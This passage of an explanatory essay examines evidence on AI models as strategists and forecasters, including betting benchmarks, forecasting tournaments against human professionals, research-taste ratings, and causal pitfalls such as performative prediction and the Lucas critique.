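| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | 202 | 26.5% |
| Dixon–Coles, a statistical formula from 1997 | −15.4% | 249 | not reported |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | 221 | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | 360 | 8.8% |
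| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | 178 | 12.7% |

The financial comparison with people is weak because it rests on two individuals and one season. The experienced bettor's own estimates implied a 38% chance of losing money over those 39 bets. Both people also had a week to build their models. The rules required a bet on every match day but allowed bets of a penny, so someone who bet pennies all season would have kept nearly all of the £100,000 and finished with more than the AI researcher or any AI model's average.

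In one run, GPT-5.4 came close to this policy. It concluded from its results that it had no advantage over the market and cut its bets to pennies for the rest of the season. Few other runs changed course so sensibly. In 7 of the 25 runs, the model never retrained its prediction program, despite receiving new results throughout. Runs that adapted fully lost 11% on average, and runs that didn't adapt at all lost 70%. But better models were more likely to adapt, so adapting can't explain the whole difference.

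Newly promoted teams caused problems in 22 runs. Luton Town hadn't played in the top division since 1992, so the league's records contained none of its matches. In one run, GLM-5 identified its apparent advantage on Luton's matches as an illusion and stopped betting on them, but it kept betting freely on Burnley and Sheffield United, which were also newly promoted.

Many failures came from not carrying out a good plan. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct version of Kelly's formula with reduced stakes, but its betting program never used the formula. Kimi K2.5 later accidentally staked about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on a single match. GLM-5 wrote three critiques that correctly identified why it was losing, but it kept losing for the same reasons. In 8 runs, the model wrote that the season was over while matches remained.

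Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more than 30 research papers on betting didn't help, but when it was given the experts' rubric, its rubric score rose to 55% and its average loss over three runs shrank to 0.7%. The model could apply much of the expert method once someone had listed what mattered, but it hadn't worked out that list from the papers or its own losses. Its method clearly changed, though three runs in a single season are too few to measure the financial gain.

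The models may have had an advantage over the people because their training data probably included the season's results. GPT-5.4 wrote in one run that it remembered the score of Burnley's match against Manchester City. The models had instructions to follow fixed rules instead of memory, and Grady and colleagues found no sign of cheating. If some knowledge of the results did affect their bets, the models would have done even worse without it.

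These models date from early 2026, and the leading developers have since released several stronger ones, so the results provide little evidence of how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would bet. They are still evidence against the idea that repetition and quick results are enough to make a task suit AI. Betting offers both, but the market's odds become more accurate as bettors improve, and luck makes a failing strategy hard to notice.

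### Judging work before the results are in

Researchers have no simulator or market for many strategic decisions, but they can ask experts to rate the choices and get ratings within days. Kinniment and colleagues at METR, whose time horizons measure mostly checkable work, included some tasks of this kind in their November 2026 update.

In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These judgments seem to conflict, though perhaps a design can be competent without being one that METR would want to use. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such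 hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found a similar division inside AI companies. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when people could easily check progress. They were significantly weaker on tasks that required strategic judgment or a good model of an adversary. Military and business rivalries usually require both.

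Choosing which research to pursue is a small-scale strategic decision, since a poor choice can waste a year before anyone notices. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to rate them. They kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident in their ratings. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 percentage points, so it may have done little better than guessing.

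The evidence from political science is more mixed. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models' study designs were better than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but that the models mostly failed to pick better questions. A reader can immediately check much of a study's design against known standards, whereas the value of a question depends on what other people later do with the answer. Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses, according to which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. Tests of research taste evidently give different results, perhaps partly because they define taste differently.

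Expert ratings measure whether a model agrees with experts, not whether its choices succeed. Nobody carried out both proposals in each of the 92 pairs to see which one taught the field more. If experts share a mistaken preference, a model that correctly disagrees with them would score lower. Training on such ratings would also teach a model to pick what raters prefer, which may or may not be the better choice.

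Allen and McDonald describe a 2023 experiment in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked on a business case that required them to combine noisy information about a company. Those who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation than those who didn't, but they finished sooner and their write-ups were rated higher for quality. The researchers could catch the mistakes because they knew the correct answer, whereas a board deciding whether to approve a factory would see only the write-up.

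## Forecasting one-off events, compared with people

A board that can't judge a factory proposal as a whole can still list events that could affect whether the factory is profitable. A rival might launch a similar product first, a government might put a tariff on imported parts, or the price of a key material might double. Each is a one-off event that will either happen or not. Savage's formula requires their probabilities, and inaccurate probabilities can spoil an otherwise careful plan.

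A single forecast of a one-off event is almost impossible to score. If an adviser puts the chance of a tariff at 70% and no tariff comes, the estimate may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the less likely outcome happened. But researchers can follow Knight's suggestion and score the same adviser on hundreds of unrelated events.

### The Brier score

The usual measure comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For N yes-or-no questions, the score is

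B = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the adviser gives 80% to a tariff, which comes, and 30% to a rival's launch, which doesn't. The first question adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second adds (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the average is 0.065. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The usual benchmark for having no information, which LSE (2023) used in an early test of GPT-4, is to say 50% every time, and that always scores 0.25.

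Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero only when p equals q. The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so skill can't remove it. It is 0.25 for an event with an even chance and about 0.01 for one with a 99% chance. A score of 0.2 could therefore be excellent for forecasts of close elections and terrible for forecasts of whether a secure government will survive the week. Comparisons are fair only if everyone answers the same questions.

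Luck also takes many questions to average out. If every event has a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who always says 80% will still get a better score than one who always says 70% about 22% of the time over 50 questions. The expected gap between their scores doesn't reach twice its standard error until roughly 340 questions.

### How far ahead people can see

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would come next. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that if experts could differ that much, it was unclear what the word "expert" meant. To investigate, Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers some 28,000 forecasts by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living.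 Many questions offered three answers, such as whether something would increase, decrease or stay about the same. On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave each answer an equal chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends.

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the experts beat chance most easily when forecasting one year ahead, and that their accuracy fell close to chance by three to five years.

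Tetlock then helped run the Good Judgment Project, which entered a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency held from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers answered questions about world affairs, most of which resolved within a year. Each year the project picked about the top 2% and called them *superforecasters*. They stayed accurate in later years, which luck alone would not explain. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary participants were 100 days ahead, and they revised their forecasts often, usually by small amounts.

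There is much less evidence for longer periods. Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Both subjects change slowly, which makes them easier to forecast than most. Still, the result suggests that accuracy declines faster on some topics than on others, so there is no single horizon beyond which forecasts stop being useful.

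Crowds do fairly well too. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, with horizons from hours to years. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, a property called *calibration*, though they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Calibration alone is a modest achievement. If 30% of start-ups fail in their first two years, someone who gives every start-up a 30% chance of failing is perfectly calibrated but can't tell an investor which ones to avoid.

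### Models catch up with the professionals

In 2023, GPT-4 forecast worse than a human crowd in the test that LSE described. Progress since then has been easiest to follow in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal online forecasting contest open to people and bots. The bots are programs that typically search the news, put the question to one or more language models and combine the answers. *British AI beats human experts in contest to predict future* (Booth, 2025) reports that a bot from the start-up Mantic came eighth in summer 2025, on a set of 60 questions. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot came third. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that no AI had won before.

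The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a cup with about fifty questions involves a lot of luck. The winner is also the best of a large field, so the winning score is bound to include some of that luck. The number of bots near the top is better evidence. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places shortly before the summer cup ended. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and he now thinks they are close.

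Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison between ten professional forecasters, whom it chooses for their past accuracy, and the ten best bots. In the spring 2026 round, the two teams shared 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots answered during the last hour and a half without access to the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus selected the bot team on a separate set of questions, so that bots couldn't get onto the team through lucky answers to the shared ones. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts, and the bots' score was

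100 · ln(b / h)

where b is the probability that the bot team gave to what actually happened, and h is the probability the professionals gave to it. Zero is a tie, and negative scores favour the professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for each season so far.

| Season | Bots' average score per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
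| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the professionals gave the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question a 60% chance, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49%, and −0.26 means they gave it 59.8%. The apparent decline in early 2025 may not have been real, because the 2024 rounds had only yes-or-no questions, and Metaculus notes that the professionals' lead tends to be larger on the numerical and multiple-choice questions it added in 2025. The spring 2026 round also had those question types, so dropping them can't explain why the gap closed.

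A tie in these data doesn't prove equal skill. The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could actually be about 6 points better. The score also gives great weight to rare surprises. If the bots give 1% to an event that happens and the professionals give it 10%, the bots score 230 points lower than the professionals on that question, or 2.3 points per question over a season of 100.

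The best individual forecasters in the summer were still people. Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals outscored every bot, though professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Adding more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Results on ForecastBench, a separate test, are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in an earlier round, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. It projected that models would catch up in late 2026. They did so slightly early, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate statistically how they would have done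 on the newer questions.

Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. The test shows forecasters that price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that by August, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had scored worse on these questions than they would have by copying the price. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, Dominus found none that had demonstrably beaten it. The leading AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest. On this part of the test, matching superforecasters may largely mean making equally good use of a price set by other people's bets.

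### Revising a forecast as news arrives

A company has to keep revising its probabilities while its factory is being built. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of updating by replaying the news from 24 December 2025 to late March 2026 to agents whose training had ended earlier. On each simulated day, an agent could search a collection of articles that grew daily, revise any of its forecasts and find out how earlier questions had turned out. The 330 questions had no listed answers, so the agent had to name up to five possible outcomes for each question and give each outcome a probability.

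The best agent, running GPT-5.5, ended with the right answer as its top choice on about 25% of the questions. Goel and colleagues also used a version of the Brier score in which 1 is perfect, 0 is what an agent gets for making no forecast, and −1 is what it gets for being certain of a wrong answer. If an agent names one answer, gives it probability p and is right a share a of the time, its average score is

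2ap − p².

An agent that is right 25% of the time and reports 25% confidence scores about 0.06. If it reports 60% confidence instead, it scores −0.06, which is worse than giving no answer. Several agents scored below zero. Even GPT-5.5 assigned at least 50% probability to its top answer in 27% of the cases where that answer was wrong.

All the agents could use new articles to improve their forecasts, although some did so only with a harness that reminded them to keep notes and make updates. They had more trouble recovering from poor initial forecasts. When the researchers started five models with the weakest agent's initial forecasts, none had raised its score to zero by the end, even though they were told their forecasts were scoring badly. Some agents also began treating explanations in their own notes as established facts. Similarly, models in long arithmetic tasks made more errors after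 seeing their earlier ones.

Another experiment measured how much this reduces accuracy. GPT-5.5 reached 17.9% accuracy when no new articles arrived, and 24.8% when it revised its forecasts as the news came in. When the researchers instead asked it each question afresh, one day before the answer became known, it reached 31.2%. Revising its forecasts therefore gave it only about half the improvement that answering afresh did. Anchoring on old forecasts probably explains part of the shortfall, but in the fresh version the agent could also focus on one question at a time instead of managing hundreds.

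No people took the same test, but for a few questions Goel and colleagues could compare GPT-5.5 with the prices on Polymarket, a large prediction market. GPT-5.5 did better than the market on the Super Bowl winner and much worse on the Grammy awards. People also anchor on their first estimates, so the experiment shows a weakness in the agents of early 2026 but not that a typical planning department does better.

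### Four agents at the World Cup

Since one forecaster can be stubborn, a company might ask several and look for agreement. Forecasts of the 2026 football World Cup give a reason to be careful about relying on that agreement. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok for the chances of a win, draw and loss in each of the 104 matches. The agents searched the web and answered about 24 hours before kick-off, so the results couldn't have been in their training data.

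All four picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches. Their probabilities also followed the betting odds closely, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. The four forecasts weren't independent, so their agreement gave little more evidence than a single forecast.

Ding and colleagues scored the forecasts with a Brier score for several outcomes, which adds up the squared errors for all three results:

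Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)², summed over win, draw and loss.

One agent gave Brazil a 55% chance against Norway, with 25% for a draw and 20% for Norway. Norway won, so the agent scored 0.55² + 0.25² + 0.8², or about 1.0, where lower is better. A forecast that gives each result a one-third chance always scores 0.667. Over the tournament, the betting market scored 0.4688 and the best agent 0.4705, so no agent beat the market, though the difference is far too small to mean much over 104 matches. On a second measure, based on logarithms, two agents came out slightly ahead of the market.

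The agents differed much more in how they used these similar forecasts. Each could stake up to $100 of virtual money on a match. Grok nearly always bet on the market's favourite and made a 10% return. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast but went against them in 58% of its bets, and it lost 18%. Staking $100 on the favourite in every match would have earned about 10%, though favourites did a little better than usual in this tournament. As in KellyBench's season of betting, an agent could make reasonable forecasts and still bet badly.

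### From months to decades

All this evidence concerns the near future. The World Cup forecasts were made one day ahead, and the FutureSim questions covered at most about three months. The spring 2026 Metaculus questions resolved within about five months. The factory's owners need forecasts five or ten years ahead, a range at which even Tetlock's experts had mostly lost their advantage over chance.

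Testing today's models at that range would take until the 2030s. Researchers can't just test them on past events, because the models' training text already contains the outcomes. They could train a new model only on text from before, say, 2010 and ask it about 2020, but it would have much less text to learn from than current models do. So nobody knows how quickly models lose accuracy over long horizons compared with people.

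Tournament questions also leave out some of what planners need. Somebody has to think of each question and define exactly what counts as a yes, but the event that ruins a factory may be one that nobody thought to ask about, which was Savage's point about the picnic. Planners also want *conditional forecasts*, such as what sales will be if the company builds the factory and what they will be if it licenses the design instead. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the AI systems the Forecasting Research Institute tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions.

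Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Companies tend to build factories when demand is already rising, so high sales after a factory opens may be partly due to the boom. To estimate what the factory itself would add, a forecaster has to hold the state of the market fixed and change only the decision. An AI system can work through many more combinations of circumstances than a person would have patience for, such as the 1,024 that ten yes-or-no factors produce. But its answers are hard to check because the company will never see what would have happened otherwise. Researchers at the institute are therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, where they can reload a saved game, change one choice and play on.

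New technology, which the manufacturer is betting on, may be especially hard for both people and AI to forecast. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. One of these, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved in November. A single miss is weak evidence, since 5% events should happen one time in twenty, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest a bias. Because people and AI share this bias, it is not a reason to prefer either.

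### When better methods hardly help

A wrong forecast can mean that the forecaster missed something, or that the information needed to get it right wasn't available. The Brier formula separates these two sources of error into (p − q)² and q(1 − q), where p is the forecast and q is the true probability, but in practice nobody knows q. One rough way to tell them apart is to have many people try different methods on the same data and see whether any method predicts much more accurately than the rest.

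Matthew Salganik and colleagues did this in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), a study better known as the Fragile Families Challenge. They used a long-running survey of American families with children born around 2000. For each of 4,242 families, researchers had recorded almost 13,000 variables between the child's birth and age nine. The challenge was to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and its level of material hardship. The organisers gave out the age-15 results for half the families, and 160 teams used them to build models, many with machine learning. The organisers then scored the models on families whose results they had kept back, using

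R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average).

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model did no better than predicting the average for every family. The best models reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average.

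For comparison, Salganik and colleagues fitted a simple formula with four inputs that a researcher chose. Three described the mother at the child's birth (race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was usually the same outcome measured earlier, at age nine. The best of the 160 entries was only slightly more accurate than this formula. The entries also resembled one another, much as the World Cup agents did. For every outcome, the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth.

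There were thousands of these families, with detailed records and six known outcomes, unlike a one-off case in an unfamiliar market. A large supply of similar cases therefore doesn't guarantee good predictions, even when conditions are reasonably stable. Much of what shaped these children's lives between nine and fifteen may not have happened yet when the researchers recorded the data, or the survey may not have covered it.

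Better predictions may still be possible. About 2,100 families is a small sample for learning how 13,000 variables interact, and with data on millions of families, a complex model might find patterns that these teams couldn't. The teams also worked in 2017, before modern language models. The challenge didn't include forecasts from social workers or teachers, so it can't show how well people who knew the families would have done.

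A model's poor accuracy is weak evidence that AI is the wrong tool. A forecast of a factory's sales in year ten will probably be far off whether a person or a model makes it. Anyone arguing that the board should rely on its own judgment instead would need to show that boards forecast more accurately, and hardly any company keeps the records needed to check.

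## Decisions that change the world the model learned from

The manufacturer's board wants to know how much of its new product people will buy if it builds the factory. Building the factory may push down prices, raise local wages and provoke rivals, but all the available data come from before it existed.

Statisticians write P(y | x) for the chance of an outcome y in cases where x happened to be true, and P(y | do(x)) for the chance of y if someone makes x true. A model trained on past records estimates the first, but anyone choosing an action needs the second. The two can differ greatly even when conditions are stable and records are plentiful.

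### Patients who looked safe because of their treatment

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could estimate pneumonia patients' risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. One program, which produced readable rules, found that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real because doctors usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

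Suppose 5% of asthma patients die under this treatment, but 25% would die at home. Then

P(death | asthma) = 0.05, but P(death | asthma, do(home)) = 0.25.

More records would give a more precise estimate of how these patients fare with intensive care, but they wouldn't show how the patients would fare at home, because hospitals rarely sent them there. Testing the model on new patients wouldn't expose the problem either, since they would have had the same intensive care.

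On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. The researchers still chose the formula for use with patients. The formula also contained the asthma pattern, but they could see and change its weight on asthma, whereas they couldn't tell what similar patterns the network contained. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer readable model to 14,199 patients, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients get earlier and more aggressive care.

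*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) criticises correcting such weights by hand. It treats the asthma weight as a symptom of an underlying mistake, which was to use a model built for one question to answer another. According to *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023), the computer scientists learned the likely cause from physicians, who knew something about their own practice that the data didn't show.

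People make the same mistake when no neural network is involved. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a statistical analysis of more than 17 million British adults in which smokers seemed less likely to die of COVID-19 than non-smokers. The analysis adjusted for lung disease, which smoking can cause, so it probably hid part of the harm. The researchers who ran it warned against reading the result causally, but policymakers at first took it to mean that smoking was protective, and France nearly left smokers out of its measures for vulnerable people.

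### The Lucas critique

Economists call a broader version of this problem the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship found under one policy may not hold under another, because people adapt their decisions to the policy. Large economic models of the time implied that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting permanently higher inflation. But if workers and companies come to expect 6% inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment can disappear.

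One of his examples concerns consumer spending. Suppose people spend a share k of what they regard as their lasting income and ignore temporary ups and downs. In past data, an extra pound of income then goes with extra spending of

k · V / (V + U),

where V is the variance of lasting income and U the variance of temporary income. If k is 0.9 and the two variances are equal, the result is 0.45. A model fitted to these data would predict that a £100 tax cut raises spending by £45. If people believe the cut is permanent, they will spend £90 more, and if they believe it is a one-off, they will hardly change their spending. The data were accurate, but they mixed two kinds of income that a policy can separate.

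Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them in response to recent errors. But he argued that this success was no evidence that the models could be used to compare policies. He expected people to adapt slowly in most cases, so a model may look reliable for some time after a policy changes. The problem is much older than machine learning. Economists built these models by hand and drew the conclusions themselves, and Lucas wrote that much of his critique was already implicit in Knight's work.

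### Forecasts that alter their own outcomes

Sometimes using the model is itself the new policy. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if using it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. Their example is a bank that charges more interest to borrowers it predicts are risky, which makes them more likely to default.

Suppose that when a lender predicts a default rate t and sets its interest rates accordingly, the true rate becomes

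0.05 + 0.4t.

If the lender starts by predicting 5%, then 7% of borrowers default. It retrains on the new data and predicts 7%, which raises defaults to 7.8%. The next two rounds give default rates of 8.1% and 8.2%, and the rate settles at 0.05 / (1 − 0.4), or about 8.3%. At that point, the forecast is correct and retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call this *performative stability*.

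The process settles because each round shrinks the remaining gap to 0.4 of its size. With a slope of 1.2 instead, each round would widen the gap. Predictions would go from 5% to 11%, 18% and 27%, and after eight rounds the formula would pass 100%. In the general theorem, retraining is certain to settle if

ε < γ / β,

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ how sharply curved the model's error function is, and β how quickly the slope of that function can change. For squared error in the lender's case, γ and β are equal, so the condition is simply a slope below 1.

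Retraining can also make predictions swing back and forth. If an app predicts a traffic jam and every driver avoids the road, the road will be empty. Once retrained on that result, the app predicts an empty road and everyone comes back. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, describes a method that slows retraining to prevent large jumps. Suppose each extra car in a forecast keeps 1.5 cars away. Full retraining then produces ever larger swings, but moving the forecast only halfway to the latest count each time makes it settle. With the same method, the predictions of the lender with a slope of 1.2 would still climb, only more slowly.

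*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that learn continuously will reach stability. But a stable point can still be a bad one. The lender's forecast of 8.3% is perfectly calibrated, yet only 5% of borrowers would default if the lender charged everyone as if nobody would. Out of 10,000 borrowers, 333 default because of the higher rates. Retraining can't reveal this because it only compares the forecast with defaults under the current rates.

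Even the lender's Brier score would be better if its forecast were wrong. At the stable point, the expected score is 0.083 × 0.917, or 0.076. Predicting zero for everyone would lower it to 0.05, because fewer borrowers would default. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable point is close to the point with the lowest error when the data respond weakly to the forecast, but with a slope of 0.4, their proof guarantees only that the two are within 80 percentage points of each other. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the point with the highest error.

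In medicine, decisions based on a model's predictions can shorten lives. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, and uses a model to reserve it for those most likely to survive six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive with or without radiotherapy, while 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive with it and 20% without. The new policy then raises the model's AUC from 0.65 to 0.75 because it widens the gap in survival between the groups, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would conclude that the model was improving.

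A prediction can also help prevent the outcome it forecasts. If doctors respond to a high predicted risk with a treatment that works, fewer of those patients fall ill, and the model's accuracy declines. Retraining or withdrawing the model because of that decline could undo the benefit. Doctors' own forecasts can bring about the outcomes they predict too, as those of the New York typhoid specialist did.

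Slow reactions make such effects harder to see. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) gives the example of a bank whose model favours people with several open credit lines. Applicants gradually open more lines to qualify, so having many is no longer a sign of reliability. If the first lender raised its default prediction from 5% to 15%, defaults would eventually rise from 7% to 11%. But if only a quarter of that increase appeared in the first year, the lender would see 8% and might conclude that the higher interest rates had done little harm.

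### Competing AI strategists

These examples involve one organisation and the people it deals with. In *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, Neshenko and Ryall (2026) study a market in which every company hands its strategy to its own AI agent. Each agent has a list of possible business models and a set of theories about what each would earn. In every period, it picks the business model with the best forecast over a fixed planning horizon. It then observes what that choice earned, but not what the others would have earned, and updates its theories by Bayes' rule.

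Such a market provably reaches an approximate *self-confirming equilibrium* eventually. Each agent's choice is then best according to its own forecasts, and those forecasts are nearly perfect for the path the market actually takes. Forecasts for options an agent has never tried can remain badly wrong.

In their example, two identical companies can each produce 22.5, 30 or 45 units. Each unit costs 10, and the price is 100 minus their total output, plus random noise that I leave out here. At first, each agent expects a profit of 837 from 22.5 units, 778 from 30 and 534 from 45. Both choose 22.5 and earn 1,013, which gives them no reason to change. If one had switched to 30 while the other stayed at 22.5, it would have earned 1,125.

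In this example, exploration could help customers but hurt the companies. If both companies switched to 30, each would earn only 900, so together they earn more by not exploring. As a result, their customers pay 55 instead of 40. Members of a cartel might communicate or threaten each other, but these agents never do.

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* makes several assumptions that favour the AI. The catalogue may hold trillions of options, and the agent's set of theories already includes the correct one. The rules linking choices to results never change, which is a strong assumption about a market. If tastes and technology kept shifting, forecasts couldn't stay nearly perfect, and falling profits might push a company to try something else. The theorem also doesn't specify how quickly lock-in happens, so a board can't use it to work out whether lock-in would take two years or two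 hundred.

The human role also rests on an assumption. Neshenko and Ryall stipulate that only people can sense that their picture of the world is incomplete, so human managers can add a business model to their own catalogues and the agents can't. They support this partly with AI's low scores on Chollet's puzzles, citing research from 2023. Since then, GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 100% on the third version of that test, though this doesn't show whether AI has the other abilities on their list, such as setting goals without instructions. They say the stipulation is their most controversial assumption and leave open whether the human advantage will last.

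In the mathematical model, widening the catalogue means that a new option appears with some probability and learning starts again. The proof doesn't require a person to find that option; a second AI system with different information could find it instead. The model therefore shows why someone should look for new options, but not that a human must do it.

Managers may also prefer not to look. In a slightly simplified form, the model has a manager search for a cheaper way of operating only if

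h · δᵈ · (2w − 1) · s / (1 − δ) > K + h · (1 − δᵈ) · V.

Here h is the chance that the search succeeds, s the saving per period, K the cost of searching and of any disruption, d the number of periods before the market settles again, δ the discount factor, V the value of carrying on as before, and w the chance that the market returns to its comfortable state instead of breaking into fierce competition. Take a company that earns 1,000 a year and could save another 100. If h is 0.5, δ is 0.9, w is 0.75, d is 3 and K is 50, the left side is about 182 and the right side about 1,405, so the manager carries on as before. Most of the right side comes from assuming that the company earns nothing for three years after a successful search, which seems too pessimistic for most businesses.

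Companies run entirely by people fall into similar traps. Neshenko and Ryall cite 2002 research by Repenning and Sterman, which found that managers who learn only from what they already do invest too little in improving their processes.

### Finding out what an action would do

The most direct remedy is an experiment in which the lender randomly charges some applicants the interest rate for a 5% risk of default and similar applicants the rate for a 15% risk. Because assignment is random, the groups differ only by chance and in the interest rate they are charged. If 7% of the first group and 11% of the second default, the difference reaches twice its standard error with about 410 borrowers in each group.

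A board deciding on a single factory cannot run a randomised trial. It can run a pilot in one town, but a pilot is too small to provoke the rivals whose response may determine whether the factory is profitable. In medicine, it would be wrong to send home half of all asthma patients with pneumonia to measure how many die, and Caruana and colleagues note that randomising patients' care just to get better data is usually unethical.

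Deliberate exploration is a cheaper kind of experiment, in which an agent occasionally tries an option that looks worse. In the two-company example, an agent expects to lose about 235 by producing 30 units for one period. Doing this once every hundred periods would cost it about 0.2% of its profit on average. That loss is small for a company that changes its output every week, but a company that builds one factory in a generation may get only one chance to explore.

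Izzo and colleagues measure how the data shifted after each recent change, which lets them estimate slow reactions without waiting for them to finish. Their method needs at least twice as many rounds as the model has adjustable quantities, so a model with five needs at least ten rounds. The method suits a lender that can revise its rates every month.

Without experiments, analysts can try to correct for bias in historical records by using a *causal model*, which sets out what influences what. Van Geloven and colleagues discuss a New Zealand model of heart disease, based on more than 400,000 people. For one example patient, it gives a five-year risk of 11% if she takes blood-pressure drugs and 8% if she doesn't. The difference probably reflects past high blood pressure, which the model left out and which is more common among people who take the drugs, rather than harm from the drugs. An analyst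 who knew each person's medical history could compare similar people, but no dataset can prove that all such factors have been included. This correction is harder for strategic decisions because records of other companies' factories seldom include the board's reasons for building them. Felin and Holweg's case for causal theories is strongest here, since past data alone can't show what effect a decision would have.

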